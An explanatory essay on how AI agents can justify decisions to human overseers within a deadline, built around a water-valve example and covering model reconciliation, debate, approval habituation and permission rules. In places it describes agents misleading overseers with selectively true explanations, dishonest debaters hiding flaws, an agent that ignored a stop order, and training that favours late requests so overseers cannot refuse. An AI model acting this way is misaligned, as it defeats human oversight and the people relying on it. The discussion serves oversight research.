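In one experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. When the researchers asked 12 people only to show that each plan was correct and the best available, most explanations listed every difference between the maps. When they asked ten other people to use as little information as they could, most explanations were minimally complete. So people can give minimally complete explanations, but they may not do so unprompted, at least when the maps are small and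 they have plenty of time.

In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's plan was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Minimal explanations averaged 2.5 corrections, and people who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the plans correctly.

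When the plan was already the best one on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring may be partly responsible, because an explanation that is sure to settle the question is worth 5 points to anyone less than about 93% confident. People also can't always see which route is shortest, but the 2017 method assumes that they plan as well as the robot.

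The robot could avoid explaining itself by following the plans the commander expected, but those cost 16 units on average, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best plans. Compromise plans that needed one correction cost 8.5. In the valve example, the plan that needs no explanation is to leave the valve open, which lets the main burst.

The results are encouraging for cases where the overseer lacks evidence. They provide little information about cases where the overseer lacks a concept, because every participant already knew what rubble was and why it would block a corridor. Participants also had no reason to think the robot was wrong about where the rubble was.

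### Two items instead of seven

Suppose the water company has a rule that the operator must isolate any main whose pressure swings keep growing. Here, that means closing the valve between the trunk main and the district. The operator knows the rule but doesn't know it applies, because the gauges look normal.

The agent can now search for the shortest explanation that changes the operator's answer. The explanation has to follow the order in the prerequisite graph, so it can't mention the doubling before the wave.

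| What the agent explains | The operator's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Leave the valve open |
| A, D or G | Leave the valve open |
| A and B, A and D, A and G, or D and G | Leave the valve open |
| D and E | Close the valve |

The agent has to consider at most nine of the 26 possible knowledge states. No single item is enough, but a wave every 40 seconds (D) that is also growing (E) triggers the rule, so the agent needs only these two items instead of seven.

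The other five items are still relevant. The engineers who wrote the rule presumably knew how waves build and had already decided that saving a main is worth cutting off a district. The rule lets the operator rely on their judgment.

Like the robot's one-line explanation, this one can stop being convincing. If the operator later hears that stopping a flow abruptly sends a pressure wave down the pipe, they may decide closing the valve is dangerous and withdraw permission. The agent could prevent this by adding that it will close the valve over four minutes, which makes hardly any wave. The explanation would then have three items, and the operator would also know why the agent can't wait until the last moment.

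### When the agent misjudges the overseer

Everything so far depends on Mᴴ, which is only an estimate. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* assumes the agent has the human's model, although Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would have to learn it in practice. If this operator has never heard of the rule, D and E won't change the operator's answer.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the operator knows the rule. It can begin with D and E and explain the other five items only if the operator still refuses. On average, it will explain 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 items. If the guess is wrong, the agent still explains only seven items in total, because D and E are part of the full explanation.

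*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) reviews several ways an agent can explain itself when it is unsure of the listener's model. The agent can choose corrections that work for every model the listener might have. It can also infer the listener's model from the alternative they suggest. For example, an operator who asks, "Why not just lower the pump speed?" probably thinks the problem is high steady pressure. The survey also reports that people value some explanations more than others of the same length, so an agent can't choose between explanations just by counting the corrections in each.

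Another approach learns from data which information people find satisfying, without using an explicit model. But a satisfying explanation may be false. The original method allowed only corrections that agreed with the agent's own model, but later work by the same group showed that an agent without this restriction could use the method to produce false explanations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) also discusses how an agent can use a model of someone's beliefs to deceive them.

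An agent could mislead the operator without saying anything false. Suppose it knows the swings come from a pump test that will end in a minute. D and E are still true and still trigger the rule. Model reconciliation formally excludes this case, because the plan must be the best given everything the agent knows, including the pump test. But the operator can't see everything the agent knows. A second AI or a colleague with access to the logs could look for a missing fact that would reverse the decision.

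### Halving the argument

An agent with no good model of its overseer can look for the first disagreement by asking. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the overseer accepts every step up to some point and none after it. The agent asks about step 500. If the overseer accepts it, the first disagreement must come later, so the agent asks about step 750. If not, it asks about step 250. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Asking about the steps in order would take about 500 questions on average. For a million steps, the same halving method would take 20 questions.

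This method, called bisection, already helps people check computations they have paid someone else to do. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum consider a client who gives the same program to several servers. The client can identify the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. *Verde* (2025) adapts the approach to machine learning, where a client may not be able to afford to repeat the work.

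If two servers report different results for the same program, their computations must have diverged at some step. Each server commits to a short fingerprint of its program's state at every step, and a referee compares the fingerprints by bisection until it finds a step that both servers began in the same state and finished in different ones. At least one server must have got that step wrong, so the referee runs only that step to check. For a million-step computation, the search takes about 20 comparisons. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of Canetti's protocols is now in commercial use, giving competing providers a reason to be truthful.

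Human beliefs are less orderly. Suppose the operator has read the log and so knows items D and E, but has never learned about waves. With the items in alphabetical order, the agent first asks about D, which the operator accepts, then about F, the forecast, which they reject, and then about E, which they accept. It concludes that the disagreement begins at F. But the operator also lacks A, B and C, so the agent will defend its forecast to someone who doesn't know that waves can build.

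Bisection works on computer programs because the state at step 500 contains everything that later steps need, so two servers that agree on that state don't need to check the first 499 steps. But an overseer may accept a statement in the middle of an argument and still lack earlier ideas that the later steps need.

The overseer may also be unable to judge a middle step. If step 500 gives the pressure at one junction in a simulation, the operator can only say that they don't know whether it is right. The agent could treat this as a rejection. Bisection would then look for a place where the operator stops following, which helps with teaching but doesn't show whether the step is wrong. A referee doesn't have this problem because it can run any single step.

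An overseer who answers each question correctly 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, and one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. The overseer may also disagree at several points, each of which needs its own search. Finding seven such points among 1,000 steps might take 70 questions, which is still far fewer than asking about every step. But if the whole argument has seven steps and the overseer lacks them all, explaining them would be quicker.

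### Asking what would change the overseer's mind

Double crux is a conversational method from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. A belief is a crux for you if changing it would change your mind about the main question. A double crux is a belief that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Once they find one, they can set the original argument aside and investigate that belief.

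In the valve example, the agent could ask the operator what would persuade them to close the valve. The operator might reply that they would have to close it if the pressure swings were growing, but that the pressure looks steady. The agent would withdraw its request if the swings weren't growing, so whether they are growing is a double crux, which they can settle by checking the log. With one question, the agent has found the two-item explanation without needing to know about the standing rule.

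Bisection asks the overseer about steps in the agent's argument. Double crux starts from the overseer's own reasons, which may not appear in that argument at all. If the operator's reason is that the district has a dialysis clinic, the agent would not learn this by asking about waves. The agent might also find that it was the one who was mistaken.

However, there may be no crux to find. Suppose the operator refuses both because the gauges look normal and because they think only a supervisor may cut off a district. Either reason is enough for a refusal, so changing the operator's mind about one won't change the answer. People may also be wrong about what would persuade them. An operator may ask for a second sensor reading, get it, and then think of another objection.

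CFAR describes double crux as a work in progress and compares its instructions to a folk recipe. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien calls the account preliminary and tentative. Asking an overseer what would change their mind seems sensible because it takes little effort, but double crux lacks the guarantee that bisection has.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the cases discussed so far, somebody could always tell which half of an argument contained the problem. Sometimes nobody can, even if they know that the conclusion is wrong.

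This problem came up in research on AI debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. The human shouldn't have to read the whole argument. If each claim rests on ten smaller claims and there are six such levels, the argument has a million claims at the bottom. The debaters choose one disputed claim at each level, so after six choices the human judges only one small claim. In a dispute about a large software change, that claim might be about which version of a library is installed.

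This works only if the honest debater can tell which claim to dispute. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports experiments with human debaters and judges on physics problems. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so they know the argument has a flaw, but neither knows where it is. Such arguments are now called obfuscated arguments.

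Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If they could always tell which, they could factor the number by bisection. The smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about 1,024 correct answers would identify it.

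Checking steps at random doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, every step they check is correct, one debater says the rest are fine, and the other insists there is a mistake somewhere, which is what the judge would also see if the argument were sound.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the judge could probably see through the factoring example, since a test for primes is much easier to verify than the absence of factors. They were more worried about the physics questions because, as far as they could tell, every question they had studied allowed obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. However, they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

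Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 claims and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are true is about 74%.

The underlying difficulty is inferential distance. The concepts and experience that give an expert a quick answer may not help find an error in the much longer argument that a layperson needs. If a 1,000-step simulation gives a result that feels absurd, the engineer at the water company might be certain that it has gone wrong without being able to say which step is at fault.

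### Betting on where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

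The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and loses points if it gets this wrong. In the middle rounds, the test is whether the estimator's probability for a claim fits its probabilities for the subclaims. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to assess directly. The prover also earns more at the start if the estimator thinks the prover's original claim is likely to be true.

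Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, and it is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same one level down, the error falls to about 0.01. The estimator can also give the original claim a low probability, so the prover gains little by making it. The argument therefore fails unless the prover can show where the estimator's doubts are misplaced, whereas in the earlier kind of debate it survived if nobody could locate its flaw.

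Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn at least a certain reward, whatever the estimator does, if it knows the answer to every subclaim that comes up and its argument is stable. They also prove that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward down using only moderately more computation than the prover, even if the argument isn't stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. It has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, since a 10% chance that each is wrong can make it certain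 that one of them is.

The shorter explanation at the valve is more stable in this sense. If the operator has a 5% doubt about each of the seven items, their doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 35%. If the explanation uses only D, E and the standing rule, their doubt is at most 15%.

The stability requirement rules out many correct arguments. A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so the protocol may reject it even when both AIs can identify it as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts with a program such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Unstable arguments also make training slow. Ignoring constant factors, training with three levels of subclaims might need 64 debates to get a useful signal when ρ = 4 and 1,000 when ρ = 10.

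The bound on the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on the hard questions for which people want debate. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question.

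The theorem has changed since 2025. The first version's definition of stability made the main result wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average over many questions. Training on such debates could make an agent less likely to give the operator an obfuscated argument, but it can't show whether the agent is right about this valve.

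## Decisions that must be made before the explanation is finished

An explanation helps an overseer decide only if it ends early enough for the overseer to decide and the agent to act before the harm occurs. Its length is the number of items the overseer is missing multiplied by the time each one takes to explain. In the valve case, the burst is 14 minutes away and closing the valve slowly takes four, so ten minutes remain for explaining and deciding.

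Suppose the operator needs 90 seconds to understand each item. All seven then take 10.5 minutes, which is 30 seconds too long even before the operator weighs the decision. If that takes a minute, only six items fit. The two-item explanation that relies on the company's standing rule takes three minutes. The 90 seconds is a guess, though, and at 75 seconds an item, all seven would fit, with a minute left for the decision.

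Reading speed sets a firmer lower limit on how long an explanation takes. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, cite an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with 4.6 characters to a word. English carries roughly one bit of information per character because so much of it is predictable. A justification of 60,000 bits needs about 60,000 characters, which is about 10,700 words counting spaces, or 45 minutes of reading. In ten minutes, a person can read only about 13,000 bits.

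The seven valve items are much shorter. At 400 characters each, they come to 500 words, which the operator could read in just over two minutes. That is a fifth of the assumed 10.5 minutes. The operator would spend the rest understanding the items, so tighter wording wouldn't save much time.

An overseer with a deadline has to settle for an explanation of the decision, because a full account of the agent would be too long to read in time, even if the overseer asked for it in advance. Suzuki and Wang prove that if an AI performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful to everything it does. A model's parameters would be a faithful explanation, but even a small model has 56 billion bits of them. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year.

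### Responding and understanding

The best measurements of how quickly people respond to urgent requests from machines come from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button. The averages in different experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

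Drivers in the same study also took about 1.35 seconds longer to react when they had more time. They check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first if they don't have to respond as fast as they can.

Drivers can respond before they have understood the situation. Lu, Happee and de Winter report that drivers who have been looking at something else need about seven seconds to regain awareness of what is happening around them. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 82 metres in the average response time and 210 metres in seven seconds. For much of the distance between those two points, the driver is steering without yet understanding the situation. In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time reacted quickly but hazardously, for example by braking severely.

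Nearly all the studies behind these figures used simulators, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. They also note a long tail of slow drivers, so a deadline that suits the average driver leaves many others too little time.

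Liang and colleagues propose a useful measure called the takeover buffer, the time a driver has to take over minus the time the driver needs. It should be small and positive. If we count explanation time as the time the operator needs, the buffer at the valve is minus 30 seconds for an explanation with seven items and seven minutes for one with two.

Pilots get even less explanation than drivers. When two airliners come too close, an onboard collision-avoidance system first issues a traffic advisory, an alert to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The system's designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds. Two airliners flying head-on at 250 metres a second each get 2.5 kilometres closer in that time, so a crew that waits for the reasons takes a serious risk.

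Crews can respond this fast because they have practised a few fixed manoeuvres and know which instruction to obey. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system was issuing a command to climb. They followed the controller and collided with another aircraft, whose own system had issued a command to descend. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. International rules now direct pilots to follow the system when its command conflicts with the controller's.

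Drivers and pilots already know what a collision is and why they should avoid one, so their response times are little help in estimating how long an operator would need to learn that pressure waves add up.

### How people answer AI agents

People supervising AI agents usually face no such emergency, but they still answer quickly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. Participants who had to approve every action took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action, which is enough time to read about 31 words.

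Participants approved 40% of the seven unrequested actions. Most allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which is arguably harmless, but they still approved 32% of the other actions. Understanding why an assistant shouldn't read private messages unasked requires no new concept. A short inferential distance evidently doesn't guarantee a careful answer, although participants may have been less careful because none of the actions was real.

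*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic measured a similar decline in a test with planted dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

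More time doesn't necessarily help. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, by which point they were writing 22% fewer comments per review. Yet the median wait rose from 3.9 hours for early reviews to 13.5 hours for later ones. The submissions were probably in a queue for most of that time.

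Some of the extra approvals may have been deserved, because the agents were improving and Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure code quality. But approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. An agent that gives its overseer an extra hour can't assume that the overseer will use any of it to think about the decision.

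### What each way of coping costs

An agent and its overseer have several ways to cope when they have too little time for a full explanation. The table applies them to the valve case, with 90 seconds for each item.

| Response | Explaining left to do | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach items A to C in advance | 4 items, 6 minutes | Training time for every operator | The emergency needs a different concept, or the operator has forgotten |
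| Follow a standing rule | 2 items, 3 minutes | Writing the rule and keeping it up to date | The situation is new, or the rule only says "ask" |
| Call a hydraulic engineer | 4 items, 6 minutes | Keeping an engineer on call | The engineer takes more than 3 minutes to reach |
| Ask four minutes earlier | 7 items, 10.5 of 14 minutes | More false alarms | The operator learns to ignore requests |
| Take a holding action | 7 items, 10.5 minutes | Some immediate harm or inconvenience | It gains too little time, or nobody can undo it |
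| Ask a narrower question | 1 item, 1.5 minutes | The operator takes the rest on trust | The agent is wrong about the rest |
| Use an independent check | The result of the check | A second system or sensor | Both systems share a blind spot |
| Explain while the valve closes | 7 items, partly after the start | The action begins before the operator has heard everything | The first steps are irreversible |

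These can be combined. A company could teach its operators about pressure waves and also keep an engineer on call, for instance.

### Preparing before the emergency

Teaching the operator about waves takes only four and a half minutes at this rate, and it lets an otherwise impossible explanation fit in the time available. But someone has to know which lesson to give. If the network could fail in 200 ways, each with its own three concepts, teaching them all would take 15 hours per operator, and operators would forget most of the lessons before using them. The best concepts to teach are those that many different emergencies share.

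Practising the decision itself also helps. In the driving studies, people responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

When a decision can't wait for a full explanation, standing rules save more time than teaching the overseer, provided that the rules settle the decision in advance. Yan let another group of participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions to be made when the action came up.

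This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but counting the time they spent on the rules, they saved only about 13 seconds on average, which could easily be chance. They also let through 60% of the unrequested actions, mostly by approving them when asked, compared with 40% for the people who had to approve everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. The comparison is somewhat weak because Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment.

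Some people make the opposite mistake and allow too much in advance. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the active users of its coding agent's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A useful rule covers a narrow situation and gives a definite answer. "Isolate any main whose pressure swings keep growing" does this, but "ask before closing a main valve" still leaves the decision to the operator.

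The company could also send the request to someone who needs less explanation. The hydraulic engineer who hasn't read the log needs four items explained, which takes six minutes. Allowing one more minute for the decision, the agent has three minutes left to get the engineer on the phone. That may be enough time if the engineer is next door to the control room, but probably not at three in the morning.

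### Gaining time

An agent that can detect the wave at a quarter of its height can ask four minutes earlier, which leaves time for all seven items, but the evidence is weaker. Suppose ten dangerous waves occur each year. If 80% of requests at the later stage concern real dangers, the operator gets about 12 requests a year. If only 40% of requests at the earlier stage do, the operator gets 25, of which 15 are false alarms. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may take an early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it.

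One compromise, drawn from the aircraft system, is to separate the early warning from the request. While the wave is still faint, the agent could tell the operator that it may need a decision about pressure waves in about ten minutes, and offer items A to C. If the wave dies away, the operator has lost a few minutes but learned something useful. If it keeps growing, only four items remain.

A holding action is a reversible step that keeps options open while the overseer decides. Liang and colleagues describe automated cars that slow down while they ask the driver to take over, which gives the driver more time and makes any crash less severe.

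A holding action can seem obvious and still gain almost no time. The main normally runs at 5 bar and bursts at about 11, so it can withstand a surge of 6 bar. Slowing the pumps until the steady pressure falls to 4 bar raises that limit to 7. But the wave doubles every two minutes, so it grows from 6 bar to 7 in under half a minute, which is less than the missing 30 seconds.

Slowing the growth would work much better. Suppose the agent could partly disrupt the rhythm of the waves by varying the pump speed, so that the waves doubled every three minutes instead of every two. Seven doublings would then take 21 minutes, and the operator would have 17 minutes instead of ten, which is easily enough for all seven items. So a holding action should act on whatever makes the danger grow. The agent has to understand the danger fairly well to choose such an action, and someone has to give it permission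 beforehand to take it.

### Asking the overseer for less

The agent could ask the overseer only whether an hour without water would seriously harm anyone in the district. The overseer could answer without an explanation of waves, but the forecast would remain unchecked.

A narrower question should at least describe what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and finds that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing its effect on the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script lets the agent execute whatever the script contains.

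Plain descriptions don't solve the whole problem. Yan's prompts used everyday language and stated the data, recipient or amount involved, but participants still approved many actions that nobody had requested.

Another option is a check that doesn't depend on the overseer following the argument. Anthropic gave the 1,053 dangerous commands from its test to an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of them, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through, so having both review every command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

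This is strong evidence that such checks work when the danger is recognisable from the command and its context. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In a separate test, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after improvements. The valve request would be harder to check, because closing the valve is dangerous in some situations and necessary in others. A second pressure sensor could confirm that the wave is real, but it couldn't show whether the main would burst.

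### Explaining while the plan runs

Some of the explanation can wait until the agent has started. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this, based on model reconciliation. The robot finds the first action in its plan that the person wouldn't expect, and corrects the person's understanding just enough to make the plan look right up to that point. It then continues until the next unexpected action. In one version, the robot also checks that later corrections won't make an earlier action look wrong.

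Researchers tested the method with people who supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. The researchers had left some facts out of the instructions, such as the need to calibrate the camera before taking a picture. The supervisor judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable. Two were questionable actions that the researchers had inserted at random.

| How people got the explanation | Accuracy | Actions they questioned, on average |
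|---|---|---|
| In parts, just before each surprising action | 85–87% | About 5 |
| All at once, at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| In parts, at random moments | 75% | 8.8 |

The bottom row shows that the parts of a broken-up explanation also have to arrive when the person needs them. But Zakershahrak and colleagues excluded everyone who missed either of the two planted actions, about a third of the participants, so the remaining differences in accuracy come from people doubting actions that were fine. The study shows that well-timed explanations reduce unnecessary objections, but it doesn't show whether they help people catch real mistakes.

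The same idea could make the seven-item explanation at the valve workable. Suppose the operator agrees at minute ten that the agent may start closing the valve while it finishes explaining. The last item arrives at 10.5 minutes, when the valve is an eighth of the way through its four-minute closure. If the operator then takes a minute to decide against closing it, the valve is three eighths of the way through, and the agent can slowly open it again. Pressure in the district might drop noticeably, but the district wouldn't have lost its supply.

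This works because closing the valve is gradual and reversible. It also requires that the agent stop when told to. Yan recounts that a researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Software outside the agent should enforce the stop.

In longer tasks, an agent can also ask questions along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compares a single check at the end of a task with checks at intermediate points. Its method places checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time people spend confirming steps, finding and correcting errors, and having the agent redo the work. If an agent has a 2% chance of an error at each of 30 steps, there is a 45% chance of at least one error by the end, and an early error can spoil everything after it.

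The 48 participants finished their tasks 13.54% faster on average with intermediate checks, and 39 of them preferred working this way. Each check also gives the overseer less to take in at once. But the method counts an error as lost time, which assumes that the agent can redo the work. Actions that nobody can undo would need a different measure of harm.

### When no answer comes

If the ten minutes run out before the operator replies, the valve stays open, whether the operator is still thinking about the forecast or has left the room. Silence therefore has the same effect as a refusal. If the agent is right, the main bursts about four minutes later.

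Waiting for permission is a sensible default for many requests. If a user doesn't answer a question about deleting a file, the file will still be there tomorrow. But always waiting would be dangerous with the valve, so no single default suits both cases.

The case for closing the valve without an answer is that the harm is limited to one district for an hour and the agent can reopen the valve at any time. The case against is that the agent may be wrong, and that silence would count as permission. This would give an agent the most freedom when nobody was watching, which is also when an attacker who had tampered with it would want to act.

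The choice of default also depends on values. Under the agent's values in the earlier calculation, closing the valve is right if the chance of a burst is above 12.5%, while under the operator's values the threshold is 50%. At 37%, the agent would close the valve by default and the operator would leave it open. The agent shouldn't settle this disagreement by acting on its own values when time runs out.

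The water company is best placed to choose the default and answer for the results. It decides how many people are on duty, it can consult the district beforehand, and it can compensate households that lose their water because of a false alarm. Blaming the operator for not responding would be unfair if there was never enough time for the explanation. The company could also have a simple, conventional controller carry out the default, which would follow more closely the security agencies' advice against leaving safety decisions to language models.

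Before any default takes effect, the agent can try a second person, but it has to start the explanation over. If the operator hasn't answered after three minutes, seven minutes remain. With one minute reserved for the decision, the agent has time to explain four items, which is all the hydraulic engineer lacks. A supervisor who lacked all seven items would be no use as a backup, whatever their authority, because the agent couldn't explain them all in time.

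### An agent that chooses when to ask

An agent that decides when to send a request also decides how long its overseer has to think. If the agent at the valve waits until seven of the ten minutes have passed, the operator has time for two items at most. Even if the request is truthful and well written, the operator may have no real chance to question it.

Training could encourage an agent to ask for approval late, even if no one intended it. Suppose an operator with ten minutes to decide approves 90% of sound requests and 20% of unsound ones. With three minutes, they still approve 90% of the sound ones but also 70% of the unsound ones, because they can't find the flaw in time. If 80% of requests are sound, the operator approves 76% of early requests and 86% of late ones, so a training method that rewarded approvals would favour asking late. If hurried operators tended to refuse instead, it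 would favour asking early.

Rewarding good outcomes instead of approvals would remove this incentive. But an agent confident in its own judgment might still expect to do better if the overseer had no time to refuse. The theorems about agents that defer to a mentor don't cover this problem, because their mentor always answers within the same time step.

A company could set a rule for when the agent must ask, instead of leaving the timing to the agent. For example, it might require the agent to ask as soon as it estimates the chance of a burst at more than 5%, and to keep a record of its estimates. An auditor could later run a separate detection program on the pressure log and compare the first clear sign of danger with the time of the request. This would show whether the agent's estimates had stayed suspiciously low until the last few minutes. Without an agreed threshold, the auditor could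 measure the delay but would struggle to say whether it was too long, since waiting for a clearer signal is often reasonable.
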